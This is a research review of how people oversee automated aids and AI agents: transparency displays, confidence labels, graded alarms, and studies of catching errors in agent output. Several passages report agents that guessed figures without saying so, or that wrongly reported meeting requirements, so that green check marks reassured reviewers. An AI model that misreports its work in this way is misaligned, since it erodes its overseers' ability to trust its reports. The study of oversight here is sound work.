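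An explanation can also be given before the work starts, so that it takes up no space on the screen. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, told 72 students in advance which factors a ship-steering aid considered, including the rules for which ship should give way. The students followed the aid's advice more and steered more safely than participants in an earlier experiment. But the researchers had also changed the aid to take those rules into account, so the students may have followed its advice more because it made more sense to them, with or without the explanation.

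### Why the reviews disagree

Researchers who have reviewed these experiments reach different conclusions. Van de Merwe and colleagues compared the results in words. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) combined them statistically, and Pharmer and colleagues, who also include Wickens, summarise the findings of that analysis. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, also combined results statistically, but was stricter about which experiments she included.

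| Review | Experiments | Conclusion about performance |
|---|---|---|
| Van de Merwe and colleagues | 17 | Mostly better, depending on the task |
| Sargent and colleagues | 81 | Large benefit for accuracy, medium benefit for speed |
| Rajabiyazdi | 46 eligible, 10 in the published comparison | No reliable average benefit |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the reviewers compared. Experimenters have used "transparency" for confidence ratings, explanations, raw data and instructions. In her slides, Rajabiyazdi asks whether such different experiments can be compared. She sorted experiments by how many types of information the transparent version added, and combined only those that added the same number.

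*Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* uses a statistical method that assumes the true effect differs from one experiment to another. It concludes that ten comparable experiments are not enough to show that transparency improves performance on average. They don't show that it has no effect either, since ten experiments with varied results leave a wide range of possible averages. The author had also not yet checked for publication bias or assessed the quality of the studies. In her own experiment, 24 engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with different explanations of a program's advice. It also found no benefit, but it was too small to rule out a modest one.

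Van de Merwe and colleagues found the clearest benefits of transparency in tasks where people accepted or rejected proposals, or supervised automation and could step in. In three of the experiments on proposals, people accepted more right proposals and rejected more wrong ones, a better result than Tatasciore and colleagues later obtained. They found little sign of a benefit where people only watched. For the planner, this makes transparency more promising for a proposed override than for a running log of routine steps.

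The experiments differed in time pressure. A student choosing a vehicle could study the graphs for up to 25 seconds with nothing else to do. The Army pilots had five seconds to respond to a warning light while also steering and managing fuel. An extra panel can be a greater burden in the second situation, even if its contents are equally good. The reviews provide little evidence on this so far, since only ten experiments remained in Rajabiyazdi's comparison, and six of those involved multiple tasks.

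**Clutter.** Extra information is harder to use if people have to search for it or interpret it. In a review for Australia's defence research agency, Bhaskara noted that the highest level of transparency did not always give the best results. This is consistent with RoboLeader, where the added details were ambiguous. Averaging results across all "high transparency" displays therefore combines some that are well designed with others that are cluttered.

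A display can improve accuracy without helping anyone catch errors. Suppose a person accepts 60 of 75 right proposals and 15 of 25 wrong ones, for 70 correct decisions. If a new display leads her to accept everything, she makes 75 correct decisions but catches no errors. Sargent and colleagues found that transparency increased people's dependence on automation as well as their accuracy, so some of the large benefit may have come from people accepting more advice. Pharmer and colleagues' summary doesn't report results separately for right and wrong advice, which would settle the question.

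Situation awareness is also hard to compare across experiments because some researchers pause the task and ask factual questions, while others ask people to rate their own awareness. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, transparency improved the answers but not the ratings, so people may not be good judges of how well they understand an automated system.

### Cause, long use and open-ended work

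These experiments can show whether the display itself affects results. Tatasciore and colleagues varied the order in which students saw the two displays and matched the difficulty of the missions, so practice or easier missions are unlikely to explain the better results. Researchers can rarely make such a comparison from logs and everyday records of AI agents, because people who choose a detailed display may differ from those who don't.

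The cause of the improvement is less certain. The fuller vehicle display added three bar graphs, green borders and markings on a table all at once. The graphs also showed scores that students would otherwise have had to calculate. Students might have decided faster because they understood the Recommender better, or because they had less arithmetic to do. To find out which, researchers could give another group the same scores without presenting them as the Recommender's reasoning.

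The experiments were also short. The vehicle experiment took two hours, and each of the Army pilots' sessions lasted ten minutes. People may still have been exploring a new display that they would ignore after a month. They might also improve with longer use, as they learn which kinds of error the system tends to make.

The Recommender was also wrong unusually often, in one mission out of four, and students learned after every mission whether it had been right. A planner might see one bad order in a hundred and find out weeks later that it was bad. Wickens's air traffic test is closer to this because the program failed only after a long run of good advice, but his participants were in an experiment, where people may expect something to go wrong.

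In 12 of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, the participants also had no training in the field. They were people such as students or local residents. Experts might make better use of detailed reasons because they know what those reasons should include. For example, a stock planner who has worked with the large customer for years could notice that the agent left out the delayed shop opening.

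Agents' work is also more open-ended than a choice between two plans. In the vehicle task, either Plan A or Plan B was right, so a student who rejected bad advice automatically had the correct answer. A planner who rejects an estimate of 1,200 still has to find a better number. A summary may be accurate in nine sentences and misleading in the tenth, and two competent people might disagree about whether it is acceptable. Researchers can't calculate hit rates or d′ for such judgements until someone decides what counts as an error.

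Finally, the explanations in the vehicle task were bar graphs of what the Recommender had actually calculated, including its mistakes, so a careful student could always find the error. A language model's account of how it reached 1,200 may leave out what actually led to the number, so a planner could study the account closely and still miss the mistake.

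## Experiments on marking estimates, advice and confidence

The planner can read a mark such as "estimate" or "low confidence" in a second, while a chart of the agent's reasoning might take her a minute. But the mark gives her much less information. "Estimate" can prompt her to check the 1,200, though it can't show her what is wrong with it. Researchers have tested such marks mainly on pilots and on people responding to alarms, and the results depend a good deal on what people could do after reading the mark.

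### A description or an instruction

The right response to ice on an aircraft depends on where it forms, and pilots can't see every surface from the cockpit. Sarter and Schroeder used this problem to compare two kinds of advice. In a moving simulator, 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a *status display* that showed where the ice was, and nine had a *command display* that showed how to respond. The displayed information was right 70% of the time.

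*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports that the pilots stalled (the wing or tail no longer produced enough lift) 30% of the time without an aid. With an aid, they stalled 18% of the time when its information was right and 89% of the time when it was wrong. These percentages combine the two displays. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, the journal article on the experiment, reports that wrong information did more harm as a command than as a description, and more harm when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

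At 70% reliability, the average stall rate is about 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89 ≈ 39%, so these pilots would probably have done better without the aid. By the same calculation, the aid would have had to be right about 83% of the time to break even. The real threshold could be higher, since pilots might follow a more reliable aid with less thought.

Bragg and colleagues point out that a command lets the crew skip the step from diagnosing a problem to choosing a response. Some pilots may notice during that step that the diagnosis doesn't fit the way the plane is handling. But pilots with the status display also did worse than the unaided group when the information was wrong. Describing the problem instead of giving a command seems to reduce the harm from a mistake without removing it, and with nine pilots in each group, it's hard to say by how much.

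Bragg and colleagues think commands may be better than status displays when a pilot has to act at once, for instance in a stall, even at the risk of a wrong action. They favor status displays when there is more time or when a wrong action would have serious consequences. The planner's $54,000 order can wait until after lunch, so a status display such as "expected demand is 1,200" is probably better than a command such as "order 900 units".

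### What more automation costs when it fails

A meta-analysis of 18 experiments measured the pattern that Wickens described in his NASA talk. The researchers ranked the versions of the automation in each experiment by how much each version did for people, and correlated the ranks with the results using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
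|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |

The trade-off looked much steeper in the six experiments comparing automation that analyses information with automation that also selects an action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. These results are the main statistical support for sharply distinguishing an agent's estimates from its recommendations.

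The meta-analysis is weaker support than it looks, because the −0.90 is an average of only two experiments. The other four have no result for a breakdown. One of those four is Sarter and Schroeder's icing study, so the meta-analysis isn't fully independent of that study. "Breakdown" means that the automation stopped and people had to do its job by hand, whereas an agent is more likely to carry on and produce a wrong answer. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a loss of situation awareness, and the overall correlation for that is a modest −0.29.

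Still, both lines of evidence support marking where an agent moves from describing to recommending. Neither helps determine whether people need separate labels for a summary and an estimate, since both are descriptions.

### Confidence that changes from case to case

In Sarter's next icing experiment, reported in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid for detecting and handling ice. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also saw its current confidence, which changed during the flight.

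Pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer stalls, and their estimates of the aid's accuracy were closer to the truth. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

That last result may explain why the display worked and the confidence labels in the 2024 vehicle experiment did not. A student choosing between two vehicles made a single decision, whereas a pilot could feel how the plane responded, see the aid's confidence drop and try something else. If so, a confidence mark on the planner's screen would be most useful while she can still change or cancel the order, and it should change if the grounds for the estimate change. News that the large customer's shop will open late ought to lower the confidence shown beside the 1,200, even if she has already approved the purchase.

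### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. Engineers usually set it to respond to weak signs of trouble so that it misses little, but this causes many false alarms, and people start to ignore it. A graded alarm also shows how likely the trouble is.

In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey compared two alarm displays with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals, which involved some subtraction, while deciding whether to repair containers that an automatic check had flagged. Half of them saw a red alarm for every flagged container. The other half saw the same flags divided into red alarms ("too high") and amber warnings ("possibly too high"). Some participants in each half could also open a picture that showed for certain whether the container was faulty.

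| Mark | How often it was right | Share repaired when nobody could check | Share checked when people could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single red alarm | 43% | 70% | 92% |
| Red alarm, graded system | 88% | 99% | 37% |
| Amber warning, graded system | 29% | 31% | 92% |

People treated the two grades very differently, which mostly helped them. When people couldn't check the alarms, those with the graded system made fewer wrong decisions than the other group. When they could check, both groups made about equally few wrong decisions, but the graded group got more of the ordering done because it spent less time checking red alarms. This experiment is the best evidence in this section that a mark can direct people's checking to where it is needed.

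The conditions were favorable, though. Participants had practised with feedback, so they had a fair idea of how much to trust each color. The check took one click and left no doubt. To check the 1,200, the planner would have to read through the sales notes, which takes longer and may still leave her unsure.

The graded system also had a drawback. About one in eight of its red alarms was false, yet people who could have checked the red alarms left 63% of them unchecked. That was reasonable given how much other work they had, but it means that people check errors less when they carry a reassuring mark. A mark like "validated tool" could therefore make it harder to notice that a program was run on the wrong inputs.

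In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested alerts with one, two and three grades on 44 students who had no way to check them. Each system flagged 68 of 100 containers, 29 of them correctly. The students made fewer wrong decisions with each extra grade because they made fewer unnecessary repairs, but the number of missed faults didn't fall significantly.

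The reported response rates show roughly how this happened. If the students couldn't tell true alerts from false ones within a grade, their average errors would have been about these:

| System | Unnecessary repairs | Flagged faults left unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| One grade (red) | 22 | 13 |
| Two grades (red, yellow) | 11 | 12 |
| Three grades (red, amber, yellow) | 9 | 9 |

With two grades, the students repaired every container with a red alarm but only 12 of the 52 with a warning. About 15 of those 52 were faulty, so the students let most of the uncertain faults through. With three grades, they repaired 12 of the 18 containers marked amber and one of the 34 marked yellow. They seem to have treated yellow like green, so the three grades worked much like a single alarm.

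A later experiment in the same laboratory tested that interpretation by adding a plain on-off alarm that went off less readily and was right 69% of the time. It beat all the graded systems. Although the alarm missed more faults, its users left the fewest unrepaired because they acted on it every time.

The threshold a designer sets for marking a figure may matter more than the number of grades of confidence. If an agent marks nearly every figure "unchecked", the planner will probably learn to ignore the word. She might catch more errors if the agent marked only the few figures most likely to be wrong, even though some wrong figures would go unmarked. This choice is uncomfortable for a company, which could be blamed for an error its software failed to flag.

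### A confidence rating that people ignored

Some confidence marks have no measurable effect. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked people whether images made of random dots contained more blue or more orange. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its verdict first. In two experiments, with 40 and 36 participants, the aid also rated the strength of its verdict, as in "Orange 2.14". In another, with 37 participants, it gave only the verdict.

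The aid raised people's sensitivity (d′) by 0.48 and 0.58 when it gave the rating with its verdict and by 0.55 when it gave the verdict alone, so people did as well without the rating.

It wasn't because the rating was uninformative. From the way Bartlett and McCarley generated the ratings, one can work out how likely the aid was to be right at any rating *r*:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−3r))

At a rating of 0.2, the aid was right about 65% of the time, which is little better than guessing. At 1 it was right 95% of the time, and at 2.14 it was almost always right. The instructions explained only that a higher rating meant a better chance of being correct.

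On their own, participants were right about 84% of the time. The aid was equally accurate when its rating was about 0.55. A participant who relied on her own judgment below that rating and followed the aid otherwise would have been right about 96% of the time. With the aid, participants were actually right about 90% of the time, which is worse than if they had copied the aid on every image.

The same gap appears in sensitivity (d′). Two independent judges who combine their evidence perfectly can reach a d′ of √(d′₁² + d′₂²). With a d′ of about 2.0 for the person and 3.0 for the aid, the combined maximum is √13 ≈ 3.6, but participants reached only about 2.5.

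Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, presented confidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a rating, a phrase, and a phrase combined with a visual scale. Performance was similar with all five formats. People's difficulty in interpreting a number like "2.14" therefore probably doesn't explain why they don't use it, and better wording is unlikely to help, at least in this kind of task.

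Participants here also gave a very good aid too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) found the same problem with 127 participants. Their results fell furthest short of the best possible when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the cases in which they had most to gain by relying on it.

One possible reason people used the colored alarms but ignored the ratings is that those in the chemical plant who couldn't check had no evidence except the color. They also had a second task, so skipping some alerts saved them work. The people judging dots could look at the image and form their own opinion, which they seem to have preferred. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants may have disregarded the ratings to save effort. The experiments differ in too many ways to settle the question, but the planner is closer to the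 people judging dots because she has a forecast of her own.

### When doubt leads people to reject good advice

The vehicle experiment showed that advice marked as uncertain can still be worth taking. Whether it is depends on how well the person would do without it. Suppose 70% of the estimates that the agent marks as uncertain are close enough to use, but only 60% of the planner's own forecasts for the same products are. If she replaces the marked estimates with her own, fewer of them will be usable.

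The students with two grades of alert made a similar mistake. Most warnings were false, so ignoring any one was usually right, but the warnings they ignored covered over a third of all the faulty containers. Whether ignoring them was worthwhile depends on how serious a missed fault is. Students lost two points for either an unnecessary repair or a missed fault, but in a real plant one may be far worse than the other.

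A low-confidence mark is safer when it leads users to check the marked item instead of rejecting it. In the chemical plant, people who could open the picture checked 92% of the warnings and made far fewer errors than those who had to guess. For the planner, a mark reading "Uncertain: assumes the large customer doubles its order" with a link to the relevant note would be more useful than "Uncertain" alone. If she has no practical way to check the number, comparing the agent's past accuracy with hers would help her more than either mark.

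### Marks on a language model's answers

None of these experiments used a language model as the aid. In the dot experiments, the same calculation produced the verdict and the rating, so the rating tracked accuracy by design. When a language model writes "I'm not sure, but demand may reach 1,200", the hedge is part of the generated text, and such hedges aren't guaranteed to appear more often on bad estimates than on good ones. Hedges that don't track accuracy can make the planner more cautious but not better at finding errors.

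*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *calibration*, how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, from *discrimination*, how well stated confidence separates successes from failures. The paper measures discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence.

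An agent can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose two agents each make ten demand estimates, and each gets eight good ones.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the eight good estimates | 80% | 99% |
| Confidence in the two bad estimates | 80% | 95% |
| Calibration | Perfect | Poor |
| Discrimination | None | Perfect |

Agent A's "80%" is accurate but doesn't help the planner find the two bad estimates. Agent B's "95%" would badly mislead her if she believed it. But a designer who had tested agent B could mark every estimate with a stated confidence below 97% as "check this", which would flag both errors.

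Rabanser and colleagues summarise the two properties with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. Subtracting it from 1, so that higher is better, gives 0.84 for agent A and 0.82 for agent B. Agent A therefore scores slightly higher, even though its confidence can't be used to identify a single error. Looking at discrimination separately is useful when designing labels.

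Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models, released over 24 months, on two sets of tasks. They found that recent gains in capability had improved reliability only slightly. They name predictability, which includes both measures of confidence, as one of the two areas most in need of research. A company that switches to a more capable model therefore can't assume that the new model's confidence is more informative. The company would have to test the model on its own tasks and reset the confidence threshold for "check this".

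These measures also apply to whole tasks rather than single claims. An agent might be 90% confident of finishing the stock plan correctly, but that figure wouldn't show the planner that nearly all of the doubt lies in one estimate, the 1,200. She needs a mark on that number itself. An agent that scores well on task-level confidence may still mark single claims poorly.

Other marks also depend on tracking accuracy. Highlighting the doubtful phrases in an answer is a form of graded alarm, so it can be only as good as the score that decides what to highlight. If it covers half the text, readers may ignore it, as the students with three grades of alert ignored yellow. A source link, like the picture in the chemical plant, lets readers check for themselves. But a link can lead to a real document that doesn't support the sentence, and it might reassure people who never open it. "Verified" is closest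 to the graded system's red alarm, which people mostly acted on without checking, so it needs the strictest standard of the three and should specify what was verified. The runtime can test the claim "Quantity matches the ordering program's output", but "Verified" beside the whole order would suggest that the demand estimate had passed a test too.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested labels that distinguish between summaries, estimates, results from validated tools, proposed overrides and commitment requests. Sarter and Schroeder's comparison of descriptions and commands comes closest, covering one of these distinctions. The rest of the evidence concerns degrees of confidence within a single kind of output.

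A direct test could use the stock-planning job. Each participant would review 100 outputs from an agent, 20 of each kind, with two wrong outputs per kind. The errors should be typical of their kind. A summary might change "may double its order" to "will double its order", an estimate might use the wrong months, and the agent might send the ordering program a quantity in cartons instead of single units. An override might discard information the participant got from a phone call earlier in the session. A commitment request might describe an order as cancellable when it isn't.

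The researchers would assign participants at random to one of five displays:

- no labels
- one general label on everything, such as "AI output, please check"
- the five labels, correctly applied
- the five labels with a suggested check, such as "Estimate: see which months it uses"
- the five labels applied at random

The general label would test whether any reminder works as well as five specific ones. The random labels would test whether people read more carefully just because the screen has labels on it. If people caught as many errors with random labels as with correct ones, the distinctions between the kinds would not be helping them.

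For each kind of output, the researchers should report how many right and wrong ones people accepted, along with d′ and c to distinguish greater skill from greater caution. They should also record what participants opened before deciding. If a label for estimates leads people to check the sales data, it has worked as intended, even if some of them then misread the data. Because participants need to replace 1,200 as well as reject it, the researchers should also score the number they choose.

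To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of wrong outputs caught, the experiment would need about 390 judgments of wrong outputs for each combination of kind and display. If each participant judged two wrong outputs of each kind, that would require about 195 people per display, or nearly 1,000 in all. The actual number would be somewhat higher because two judgments by the same person tend to be alike. A first study could drop the suggested checks and the random labels and still answer the main question with about 600 participants.

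Students given three grades of alarm behaved much as if there were only one. Planners given five labels might likewise sort everything into "fine" and "needs a look", which an experiment could test. If people open the same evidence for a summary as for an estimate, the summary and estimate labels could be merged without loss.

Finally, a few outputs should have a false label, such as a guess marked "validated tool". In the chemical plant, people with the graded system left most of their red alarms unchecked, so participants with labels may accept more of these guesses than participants without them. Comparing the harm from false labels with the benefit of correct ones would show how accurate the labels must be to do more good than harm.

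## Experiments on finding errors in AI agents' work

Researchers have begun to measure how well people catch AI agents' mistakes when using displays that mark steps, sources, assumptions or test results. Nobody has yet run such an experiment on the five labels.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, the Microsoft Research prototype. Each study had 12 participants, who all worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

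### A guessed ticket price

In the first study, participants had the agent do three jobs at once. It had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, save a list of the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets.

Even with a person overseeing the agent, one of nine completed attempts at the pizza order went wrong, as did five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three found the right answer.

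The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, and residency affects the ticket price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. An "estimate" label on the youth price might have alerted the three people who didn't notice that the agent had guessed it. The label wouldn't have revealed the assumption about residency, because the non-resident price was a real price rather than an estimate.

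Participants who noticed a problem didn't always check the agent's work, either. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

### Steps, sources or assumptions

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter summaries of the agent's work. Participants looked at finished runs and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also say that they had too little information to tell, which counted as correct for some questions.

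- The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The *citation* summary explained the answer in a short text, with phrases linked to screenshots.
- The *specification* listed what a correct answer had to satisfy, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
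| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best, and participants liked the list of assumptions. One said that citations lead the reader down the path the agent took, while assumptions show that there were other paths.

The differences are less certain than the percentages make them seem. For wrong answers, the percentages represent 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each summary also came with its own questions, so the specification may have had the easier ones. Participants took about a third longer with the specification and went back to the agent's full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations, so some of the improvement may have come from extra reading. Several people found the specification confusing because it was disconnected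 from the order of events, which may have led them to check the trace.

### More confidence, but no more errors caught

The third study tested a design that combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. A green check mark meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it was unknown whether the agent had met it, and a red cross meant that something contradicted it.

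Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this design and four with Magentic-UI's usual trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the usual trace and 77% with this design, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages are enough to work out where that difference came from.

| | Usual trace | Combined design |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
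| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 4.5 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught the same number of wrong answers as before. As in the experiment with uninhabited vehicles, accuracy rose only because they accepted more right answers.

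The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the usual trace, people were less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones, so doubt was a useful reason to look again. With the combined design, they were about equally confident in both.

These results come from very little data. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured the effects with Hedges' g, an effect size similar to Cohen's d. For accuracy it was 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the design could have reduced accuracy moderately or improved it a lot. The interval for faster error finding also includes zero. The interval for confidence in missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88 and is based on 11 missed errors with each display.

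Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves to check the answer. This may have hidden a difference between the displays, one that would appear in ordinary use, where people have less time.

The researchers wrote the combined design's requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand, which also gave it an advantage that a product wouldn't have. Software that generated them automatically would sometimes highlight the wrong passage or leave out an important assumption.

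### Why a sensible process and a green check mark can mislead

In the second study, half the participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

This reasoning has some basis, since another participant caught an error by noticing that the process had no step for checking whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. A list of steps can help users notice a missing step, but it is much less useful when the agent took the right step and did it badly, for example by opening the right page and reading the wrong row. The flowchart would show "Read ticket prices" whether the agent read the right row or the wrong one. Shortening the trace makes this problem worse, because the details that get cut are often the ones that would show the error.

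A green check mark meant only that the agent had reported meeting a requirement, but a user could easily think that someone had verified it. When the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the researchers still gave the requirement a check mark, as an automatic system reading the trace might have done. One participant complained that the mark made the system look "100% confident". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the check marks contributed to the misplaced confidence, but they didn't test the marks separately from the rest of the design.

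For the stock planner, a check mark beside "Delivery before 1 June" would be safer if it came with its source, because "Supplier confirmed" and "Agent's reading of the supplier's website" warrant different levels of trust.

Plans written before the work starts can mislead, just as summaries written afterwards can. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent in a simulated environment for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out. The researchers examined what happened when people took part in the planning, the execution or both.

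Taking part helped people repair imperfect plans and fix errors during execution. But it didn't make their trust better match whether the outcome was correct, and He and colleagues think plausible plans may have misled them. Taking part also made the work more mentally demanding, left people less confident in their decisions, and made the plan worse in some tasks.

Confidence dropped in this study but rose with Magentic-UI's combined design. Editing a plan may make people more aware of what could go wrong, while a tidy list of met requirements may reassure them. In both studies, people's feelings did not become a better guide to whether the agent was right.

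There is also some evidence that showing users a verdict does more harm than showing them the material behind it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI-generated answers using either retrieved passages or a language model's explanation. Both made checking faster without lowering overall accuracy. But the explanations also included a recommended decision, and people who saw them were worse at detecting errors. This resembles the icing experiment, in which wrong commands did more harm than wrong descriptions. A green check mark is also a recommendation to accept, so it may carry the same risk.

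### Checks that could not have found the defect

People can also do a lot of checking and still miss an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a *silent defect*, which the study's automatic check didn't detect. In the remaining two, the code failed the check, and a comment pointed out the problem.

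Participants had to get a "passed" result before they could hand in their work. They were told in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions, so passing didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. Their average confidence on these tasks was 4.1 out of 5. When they handed in defective code, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of 43 cases (79%).

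Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified the visible failures, as one would expect when the software shows the problem and blocks users from continuing until the check passes. They don't give a comparable detection rate for these failures, or separate confidence ratings for the visibly failing and correct tasks.

The researchers could trace what happened to each silent defect by combining logs of people's actions with the messages they sent to the agent.

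| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Added only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but one unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than the required check. The most common problem was that their extra checks would have given the same result whether or not the code was defective.

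In one task, for example, the agent had to write code that added up each gym member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the defect, and testing a cancelled charge wouldn't, because the code handled cancellations correctly. Testing a $50 charge with a $50 refund would expose it, because the code would return $50 instead of zero.

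Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests. That can work if the person understands what the tests cover. Otherwise, they get another reassuring message that doesn't show whether anyone has tested the refunds.

The refund defect was the easiest to catch, and nine of 12 people fixed it. Only one of 12 fixed a scheduling program that merged classes when one began at the exact moment another ended. Average confidence in the two tasks was 4.5 and 4.1, so people had little sense of how much harder the second defect was to find. The overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

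People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a defect, but their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat better. These ratings averaged 4.1 out of 5 for the defects they fixed and 3.5 for those they missed. People also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded, though some of that time must have gone into repairing the code. Asking users "What did you check?" before approval might therefore be more informative than asking "Are you sure?", although nobody tested this.

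More skilled Python programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results suggest that using agents a lot doesn't teach people where the code is likely to fail, and that a label reading "Check edge cases" would be most useful to people who can already think of those cases.

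After three tasks, people learned which of their solutions had really worked, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. In the second half, their checks were more often relevant and they recognized the evidence more often, though they didn't make extra checks more often. Practice may explain part of the gain. Still, a list of past orders she approved that turned out badly could help the planner more than another warning.

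A visible failure may also make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

### Marking the guesses in a plan

Several participants in the Magentic-UI studies wanted to see the agent's assumptions. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) presents a code editor add-on that shows a coding agent's assumptions before it starts work. The add-on turns the agent's plan into a document that the developer can question, edit and send back.

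The researchers first interviewed 10 people who work on software. Six said they skimmed plans or limited how long they spent on them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One had become used to pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

Waypoint instructs the agent to list its important assumptions and state what each one rests on:

- evidence in the existing code, with the file named
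- a named outside source
- a test that the agent will run later
- nothing beyond the agent's own assertion

If the code doesn't support an assumption, the plan must either point to a test that will settle it or explain what happens if the assumption is false. Of all the displays, this one comes closest to labelling how an agent arrived at a claim. In the stock example, an entry might read: "The large customer will double its order. Unsupported. If this is wrong, the company buys about 200 units too many."

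Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with their agent's ordinary planning mode. Half used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, and half used Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | Ordinary planning mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Requests about what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
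| Requests about how the plan was presented | 12 | 7 |
| Felt able to judge the assumptions (1–5) | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Willing to let the agent carry out the plan (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.9 |

Encouragingly, developers using Waypoint spent more of their effort asking what the software would do and how anyone would know that it worked. They took more than twice as long, though that includes time spent waiting for the agent to revise the plan.

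It is less clear whether they understood the plans better. Fifteen of the 16 said they did, but their scores on a three-question quiz did not differ significantly. Only one question was about the plan itself, so the quiz could easily have missed an improvement. Still, people became more willing to authorise the work without any measured gain in understanding, a milder version of the problem with Magentic-UI's combined design.

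The study also can't show whether Waypoint helps people catch false assumptions, because Felder and colleagues didn't plant any. When agents later carried out all 32 plans, every program passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, including one whose agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes. These tests, too, covered less than a user might assume.

The agents did follow more of the developers' own additions with Waypoint (31 of 33) than without it (11 of 18). But the two sets of additions differed, and Waypoint also gave the agent extra instructions for carrying out the plan, so the marks on assumptions may have contributed little to the increase.

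In Waypoint, an assumption counts as accepted unless the developer rejects it. Felder and colleagues chose this because they feared that people would click through a long series of confirmations without reading them. But an assumption the developer considered and accepted then has the same status as one she never saw. A planner using such a tool would benefit from a separate "not reviewed" mark, at least for assumptions that could cost a lot of money.

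### Showing what else the agent could have done

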